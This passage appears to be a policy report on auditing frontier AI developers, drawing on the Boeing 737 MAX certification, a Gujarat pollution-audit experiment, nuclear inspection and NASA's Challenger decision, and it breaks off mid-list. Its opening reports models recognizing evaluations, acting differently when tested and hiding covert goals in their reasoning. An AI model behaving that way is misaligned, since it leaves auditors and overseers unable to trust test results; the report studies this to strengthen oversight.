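Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. During training meant to improve its capabilities, o3 went from saying that it was being evaluated 2 percent of the time to saying so more than 20 percent of the time. These figures include only the suspicions that the model stated, so the true rate may have been higher. Newer models can also be good at recognizing evaluations, like the two that recognized Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents.

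Surprising the company does not solve this because the model can pick up clues from the task itself, such as an implausible company, a suspiciously tidy set of files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Staff have no time to prepare for an unannounced visit, but if the auditor runs a standard test, the model still sees the same clues.

Transcripts of ordinary internal work are more informative on this point, because an auditor who samples them can see how the model behaves on real jobs that nobody staged. But everyday work may contain few opportunities to do something catastrophic, so a clean sample is weak evidence of how the model would act if it had one. The model may also know that monitors read its work, or wrongly believe that a real task is a test, as in Anthropic's incidents. An auditor should not dismiss harmful behavior just because the model thought the task wasn't real.

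Preserved records can also make tests more realistic. An auditor could restart a model partway through a genuine transcript, where there may be fewer signs of an artificial setting. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", in which the company's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment. But the model readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, so a scenario based on a real incident revealed a tendency that the standard tests had missed. It is unclear whether the model had recognized those tests as tests.

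Developers should also keep earlier versions of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, on models that appear to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of this can increase during training and then disappear from view as the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An auditor who tests only the finished model could miss these signs, whether or not the inspection is announced.

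Whatever tests they use, auditors should report how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and give the results for those runs separately. If a model behaved well in 95 percent of all runs but in only 70 percent of runs with no such mention, the lower figure would probably be the better guide to its behavior in real work.

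## What happens when a company certifies its own safety?

Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking that American law assigns to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In this system, called delegated certification, the FAA authorizes selected company staff to approve designs and tests on its behalf. These delegates know the company better than any resident inspector could, but the company pays and promotes them.

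The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated some of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing itself. This helped a dangerous flight-control system get approved, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Unlike Boeing, which was checking its work against federal rules, AI developers mostly check theirs against rules they wrote themselves.

### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer has to show that a new airplane design meets federal safety regulations, and the FAA has to agree before it approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA has let company employees make some of these decisions for more than 50 years. Under the current program, which dates from 2005, it authorizes a unit inside the company whose members act for the FAA. Regulators in most other countries delegate too.

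Regulators delegate certification work to companies for reasons of expertise, volume and cost. Engineers who work on a system usually understand it better than a government generalist, and a new airliner generates a huge amount of paperwork. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airplane programs. To do the work itself, the FAA would have to hire many more specialists, probably in competition with Boeing.

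The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk approvals and keep the novel and safety-critical ones, but it delegated far more, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the airplane.

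### How a minor system became a powerful one

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. In its original form, MCAS acted only at high speed in unusual maneuvers and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air.

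Aviation regulators grade a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require more protection at each step. No single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. According to Indonesia's final accident report, Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, and so did not have to provide a second sensor as a check.

Boeing did grade one MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by one in 1,000, representing the chance that the airplane would be in the relevant flight conditions at the time:

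1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The system itself could therefore fail 1,000 times as often as the limit seemed to allow. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which pilots should have been able to overcome. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the reviewers found no studies to support it. In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly cited this finding in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA.

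The risk grew when Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, as the following timeline shows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing staff decide to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, partly to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A delegate approves the plan. |
| April 2015 | The FAA delegates several flight-control reviews to Boeing but keeps a safety analysis that covers MCAS. |
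| March 30, 2016 | Boeing managers allow MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asks the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agrees does not know about the redesign. |
| December 2016 | The FAA delegates approval of the safety analysis it had kept. |
| January 2017 | The FAA rejects a second safety analysis that covers MCAS because it needs corrections, and delegates approval of the corrected version. |
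| March 8, 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737 MAX. |
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board. |

After the redesign, MCAS could move the stabilizer through its full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, less time than the pilot in the simulator took to react. It could also activate again after the pilots corrected it. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air pilots countered it more than 20 times.

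Boeing has said that it repeatedly told the FAA about the expansion of MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the wider range but its certification engineers were not told. Boeing did not update the certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. According to The Columbian, the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he had not known about the system's increased power when he recommended delegating its approval. As at OpenAI in June 2026, the people making the decision lacked important information that others in the organization had.

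### What Boeing's delegates could see

In December 2015 a Boeing delegate emailed a colleague to ask whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which delegates raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

Reporting a concern could also be difficult. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure". Under Boeing's procedures, delegates were to try to resolve a problem within their unit before involving FAA experts, and to file a summary of any direct conversation with the FAA. Problems with independence had arisen earlier. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the FAA required the two most senior people in Boeing's unit not to advocate for the company.

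Democratic staff wrote the House report, which examined delegation only at Boeing and so does not show how well the program works elsewhere. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions about Boeing in 2021. It found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that delegates were independent enough, and that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

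Yet the same inspector general reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, FAA staff drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS. They found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no rule violations, so an auditor who checked only compliance could have passed the 737 MAX even after the first crash.

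### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is aviation's safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent over roughly two decades. Manufacturers approved much of their own work throughout this period, so extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

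The record does not show that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect safety. The American figures exclude both 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. Most of the record comes from well-understood technology, whereas delegation failed badly on a new system. That is a warning for AI developers, whose models regularly gain new abilities.

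Regulators who do the work themselves can also miss things. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, investigators found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It also concluded that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, which is an informed expert judgment but cannot be tested.

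### Reform, a missing panel and the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each delegate at the largest manufacturers, makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with delegates' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features. These provisions directly address most of the failures in the MCAS case.

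The FAA had already taken back some of the certification work from Boeing. When it recertified the 737 MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance decisions on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The 2020 act also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its delegation unit. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation against delegates but had not eliminated them, because managers could still affect a delegate's pay or layoff ranking. A law against interference helps less if a manager can punish a delegate months later in an ordinary pay review.

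On January 5, 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, killing nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and that the airplane had left without the four bolts that should have secured it. The blowout resulted from a production error rather than a bad design decision by delegates.

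The failure also showed the limits of taking delegated authority back from a company. Since 2019 the FAA, not Boeing, had issued each new 737 MAX its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual airplane is fit to fly. But a government inspector making final checks on a finished airplane could not easily see that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall. The inspector would have needed to be in the factory when workers reinstalled the panel, or to compare the repair records with the work.

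The FAA later used this reasoning to return some of Boeing's powers. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternating weeks. FAA (2025) explained that this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026, the agency let Boeing issue all of these certificates again. The change covers individual airplanes, not approval of new designs (Airways).

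The FAA restored Boeing's power to certify newly built airplanes after an eight-month review found that Boeing's checks and its own produced comparable results, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Having Boeing and the FAA do the checks in alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare them, because the airplanes came from the same production lines. But Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was watching, and they were checking airplanes against an approved design. The result is much weaker evidence that they would resist pressure over an unfamiliar system such as MCAS. In mid-2026, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open, including one to update the rule on how manufacturers integrate new technology into older designs.

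### Nuclear plants will run their own attack drills

American nuclear plants will also soon take over a security test from their regulator, the NRC. Since 1991, the NRC has staged mock attacks to check whether a plant's guards can protect it. On April 3, 2026, its commissioners approved a plan to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The plants will then lead the drills while NRC staff observe. Annual inspection hours for this work will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48 percent.

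The NRC will still choose the target of each mock attack, but the plant's operator will have a say in the planning and in how the attackers break in. The agency will also stop describing results as "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, argued that operators know their own buildings and can make the drills more realistic, and that both sides will learn more if neither is trying to win.

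This may well improve the training, but it makes the drills a weaker test. A security manager who knows about a vulnerable entrance has little reason to suggest that the attackers use it. Without a verdict, outsiders will also find it harder to see how often the guards failed. The NRC could get most of the training benefit by letting plants run practice drills while still planning and grading some drills itself. An AI developer that helps plan an attack on its own safeguards has the same conflict of interest.

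### AI developers write the standard as well

An AI developer usually writes its own safety framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders do some testing, but the company can generally overrule them. METR's objections to Anthropic's risk assessment, for example, had no legal effect on whether Anthropic could keep offering its models.

Delegated certification gives the regulator three advantages that AI regulators mostly lack.

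| | Delegated certification in aviation | Self-assessment at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Federal regulations and guidance | The company's own framework, which it can revise |
| People who approve the work | Named delegates who act for the FAA, with legal protection against interference | Managers or committees who act for the company |
| Withdrawal | The FAA can take back individual approvals or the whole authorization | American developers generally need no approval to release a model, so there is none to withdraw |

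AI law has partial equivalents. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not make any of them responsible to the state for approving a release. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, although the company does not need the Commission's permission to release it.

None of the three advantages prevented the 737 MAX crashes. The federal standard included an unsupported assumption about pilots' reactions. Delegates gained their strongest protections, and the FAA withdrew powers from Boeing, only after the crashes. But the three advantages did make the system easier to repair. Investigators could compare Boeing's decisions with public rules and see which approvals the FAA had delegated, and Congress could change the delegates' legal position.

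Named delegates would be the easiest of the three to introduce for AI. Regulators do not yet know enough to write a complete technical standard, but they could require a qualified employee to sign each important safety claim, such as that monitors cover all internal AI agents. That employee would need a legal duty to report serious doubts to the regulator, since Boeing's delegates had no such duty and often kept their concerns within the company. The regulator would also need to hear about any unexplained dismissal or pay cut affecting that employee.

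The signature should apply to a specific version of the system and its permissions. Otherwise a developer could get approval for an AI agent with narrow powers and later expand them, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Internal auditors

A company can also make its internal oversight more independent by setting up an internal audit department. The department checks how the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines do not control its findings. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) recommend that frontier AI developers consider creating one. They found little evidence at the time that outside checks covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

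Their auditors could examine models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), and governance (including who can stop a release). Gomez and colleagues expect a governance audit to cost less than a model audit and to stay valid for longer, because decision-making powers change less often than models do. But they see value in combining all three, despite the higher cost, because only tests of the model provide direct evidence of what it can do.

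Staffing involves a similar compromise. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outside specialists are more independent. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief audit executive who brings in outsiders when necessary. The design is reasonable, but its effects are unknown because it draws on auditing standards and AI governance research rather than a trial at an AI developer.

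An internal auditor at OpenAI could have told the board about the gaps in the company's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. But BP also had internal auditors, and managers at its Texas City refinery did not fix many of the problems those auditors found. An AI developer's board may also be as eager as its chief executive to release a model, especially if the company's founder dominates the board.

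The EU's code of practice asks companies to make a board or similar body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but lets them decide who does the checking. It would be safer to let the chief audit executive go to a regulator as well, and to require the company to tell the regulator if it dismisses that person. The auditor would then be closer to the position of an aviation delegate, with someone to turn to outside the company.

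### Outside reviews of compliance

A developer can also hire outsiders to check whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by May 2025. These reviews are voluntary, unlike the audits Illinois will require from 2028.

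Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance, partly because studies in other settings have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. But reviews cost money and take staff time, employees may censor themselves, and a mistaken favorable result could create false confidence. Reviewers could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but the count covers many kinds of third parties, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers are to blame.

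How useful a review is depends heavily on its design. Homewood and colleagues outline three versions, and the least and most demanding differ greatly.

| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with domain experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is meant to work, such as policies and organization charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems |
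| Method | Reads the framework as written | Turns the framework into a detailed list of controls and checks each one |
| Publication | The company says that a review took place | The company publishes a summary and gives key outsiders more detail |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay | The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

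The minimalist review might help a company learn how to organize a better review, but it would give the public almost no assurance. A company could fail the review badly, announce that it had taken place and release its model on schedule. The reviewer would also rely on the kind of documents that misled auditors at Texas City.

A comprehensive review could find real failures. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate monitoring" of internal AI agents. To check this, a reviewer has to establish which agents the monitors should cover, how quickly staff should respond to an alert and who can shut an agent down, then compare the answers with the logs. The developer and the reviewer should agree on the list of controls beforehand, so that the developer can't choose the easiest interpretation once it knows the results. They should also publish as much of the list as security allows.

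Even a comprehensive review checks whether a company kept its safety commitments, not whether those commitments are adequate. But the reviewer can expose some weak commitments without judging how much risk is acceptable. If a commitment is so vague that no evidence could show a breach, the reviewer should report it as untestable instead of counting it as fulfilled.

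## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A company usually chooses its outside reviewer, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Illinois will keep this arrangement for its audits of AI developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would license the largest developers' verifiers but still let each developer hire its own.

The best evidence on how audits are affected when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and other people rechecked the auditors' work, false reports fell by about 80 percent.

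### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year, because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each factory hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

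*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the audit results unreliable, despite the system's safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

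For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees |
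| Repeat measurements | None | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of readings without warning, typically ten days later |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59 percent. They had reported 73 percent of factories as just under the limit, when only 19 percent were. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

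The new system cut that figure to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

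About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the other factories, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times as high, and in more than 70 percent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. More honest auditing changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

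### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues can credit these results to the package but not to any single part. Every factory in the new system received the same combination, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

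They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the money without doing a better audit. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win work even when someone rechecks a few readings. This is economic reasoning rather than an experimental finding, but it should worry a legislator who plans to adopt only the cheapest part. Gujarat had already tried compulsory rotation on its own, and auditors still filed false reports.

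Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The misconduct in Gujarat was also unusually crude, since auditors were inventing numbers. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told Quartz (*India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*) that the advice to assign auditors was probably less relevant to American environmental agencies, because automated equipment often measures emissions there. An AI developer's logs might limit invention in the same way. A lenient auditor would more likely ask for fewer logs, accept a weak explanation or describe a serious fault in mild language,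 all of which are harder to detect than a false reading.

### Accountants, fee-funded inspectors and nuclear peers

American public companies still pay their financial auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to decide who may audit public companies, inspect auditors' work and punish bad audits. The same law made a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

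The board's staff reported that in about 46 percent of the audits inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A public overseer can therefore find weak audits, but they were still common after two decades of oversight.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would catch careless work more easily than leniency by an auditor who documents everything properly.

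Government inspectors can also depend on money from the companies they inspect. The NRC bills nuclear plants by the hour for inspections, but a plant cannot choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector. American savings banks had more choice before the financial crisis. Their regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by their fees, and a lender could join or leave it by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it joined in 2007. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, and criticized the agency for deferring to the bank. Congress then abolished the agency. The comparison suggests that fees are much less dangerous when the company cannot switch inspectors.

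The American nuclear industry also inspects itself. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams of INPO staff and experienced employees from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The companies pay for the inspections through their dues. They have a strong reason to want honest grades, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

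INPO cannot fine anyone, but its grades affect what a plant pays for the property insurance that federal rules require. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with others, which can be embarrassing.

The public does not see the grades. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from testing whether poor grades predict trouble. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO safety reports from a public interest group, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them.

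Peer pressure has sometimes worked only after the regulator acted. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees recounts this in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* and concludes that INPO's influence depends on the regulator's backing.

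AI developers would find this model hard to copy. Most power companies served separate regions when they founded INPO, whereas an OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic would be visiting a direct competitor with valuable secrets. Insurers would also have less influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for AI audits because they profit from estimating risk accurately. But an insurer has no past AI catastrophes to base a premium on, and the worst losses could exceed the most it would have to pay.

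### When should a government do the work itself?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Governments tended to be more involved where auditors handled sensitive information, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Aviation authorities help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, while officials oversee the auditors.

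For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They think private firms under public oversight could perform governance and security audits more efficiently, since such audits are well established elsewhere. They also suggest appointing private auditors from a pool according to their expertise, and funding the work with both public money and industry fees. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the public share of this work.

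Their study did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so it is better evidence of how governments divide the work than of how they should divide it. A governance audit of an AI developer meets all four of their conditions for public involvement. The auditor may need to read security logs, unreleased test results and board minutes, and nobody is sure which matter most. A sensible division would let private firms gather the evidence while a public body appoints them and can overrule a favorable verdict.

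### The rules evaluators have set for themselves

AI evaluators have tried to write standards before governments do. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations have signed, including several who run evaluation organizations. They ask AI developers to meet five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. No frontier AI developer owns or governs them, gives them other significant business or makes any payment depend on what they find.
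- Several organizations with different expertise take part, and they can report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the board without a filter and publish their findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material.
- Developers do not retaliate, and evaluators have reason to expect that their funding will survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

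The conditions would stop the crudest kinds of influence, but a developer could still choose its evaluators and pay them a fixed fee. Factories in Gujarat could get clean reports without writing a reward for them into the contract, because auditors knew that clean reports won repeat business.

Some evaluators have stricter funding policies than others. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI developers and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, so donors can support a sizable evaluator. But donors' priorities can change, and a legally required audit would have to continue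 even if they did.

Apollo Research generally charges the organizations it evaluates a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from those organizations. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

Anthropic has questioned the company-pays model while using it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and added that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already had a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's models. This partnership is hard to reconcile with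 the Forum's condition against other significant business.

Evaluators' careers create conflicts of interest that payment rules do not address. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the industry and to a small circle of donors. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman criticizes the Forum's earlier independence standard, AEF-1, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access if its report is harsh.

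These ties do not prove that anyone has softened a finding, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk assessments. But the worry about access is well founded, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this pressure.

### A pooled fund for AI audits

Forty-two audit firms worked in Gujarat in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organizations testing frontier AI, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred specialists in total. Many of these specialists have worked for a developer or might like to. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR competes directly with AI developers for staff.

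Suppose six organizations could audit a developer's governance, but two have conflicts of interest with that developer and another lacks the right expertise. That leaves three, and the developer can easily guess which ones they are. Choosing among them at random still helps, because the auditor would not owe the job to the developer. A public body could get much of the same benefit by appointing the most suitable of the three, provided the developer has no say in the choice.

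A pooled fund for AI audits might work like this:

1. A law requires every large developer to pay a levy, set by a formula such as a share of its spending on AI development.
2. A public body accredits auditors, who disclose their investments, past employers, current job applications and major donors.
3. For each audit, the body removes auditors with serious conflicts and draws at random from those with the right expertise. The developer can object only by proving a specific conflict or security problem.
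4. The fund pays a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work, whatever the auditor finds.
5. A second team repeats a random fifth of the checks that have a definite answer, such as how many severe alerts nobody opened. Auditors who repeatedly get these wrong lose pay or accreditation.
6. The public body receives the report at the same time as the developer.

Money would not be the main difficulty. Hiring 100 auditors at a generous $1 million each per year, including overheads, would cost $100 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of the combined revenue of five companies with annual revenue of $5 billion each, the threshold for the strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act.

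Repeat checks will be harder to arrange at AI developers than in Gujarat, where two teams could measure the same wastewater. Two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety chief has enough authority. If the fund paid them to agree, they would learn to give the conventional answer, so bonuses should depend only on factual checks. On matters of judgment, the second team could write its opinion before seeing the first team's, and the public body could publish any disagreement.

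The fund would also not remove an auditor's reason to be gentle with a developer they hope to join. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. A long ban on everyone with industry experience would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems, so the strictest rules should apply to those who lead an audit and sign its conclusions. Former employees could advise them but not make decisions. The fund could also pay lead auditors while they wait to join a company they have audited, so that the waiting period would deter fewer people from becoming auditors.

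Developers might try to influence the fund instead of the auditors, by lobbying for a smaller levy or friendlier accreditation rules. Setting the levy by a formula written into law, and giving the fund a reserve of a year or two's spending, would make it harder to punish the fund for an embarrassing report. The law also has to require developers to give assigned auditors access, because a developer that can turn an auditor away regains most of its power to choose.

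Developers could test a smaller version before any law passes. Two or three could pay into a fund run by an outside administrator, who would assign evaluators to some audits while the companies chose evaluators for the rest. A separate team would then repeat a sample of the factual checks from both groups without knowing who had chosen the original evaluator. A handful of audits would be too few for a statistically conclusive comparison, but each could yield hundreds of checks, enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in Gujarat.

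## Can an audit detect standards that are slipping?

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid can pass a developer whose standards have slipped, because one that relaxes its rules a little every year may comply fully with the current version. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm.

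Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Investigators of two later American spacecraft found a similar pattern, along with signs that an auditor could have noticed beforehand. An auditor would see most of those signs only by comparing current practice with the original requirement. The same comparison shows that AI developers have relaxed several commitments in their safety frameworks, although not all of these changes amount to drift.

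### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly risked the crew's lives. The book rejected the explanation, which many people had accepted, that NASA managers knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule.

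Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA and its contractor repeated for years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as heat damage to a ring.
2. Managers formally acknowledged it as a problem.
3. Engineers studied the evidence and often made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty.
4. Managers formally accepted the remaining risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

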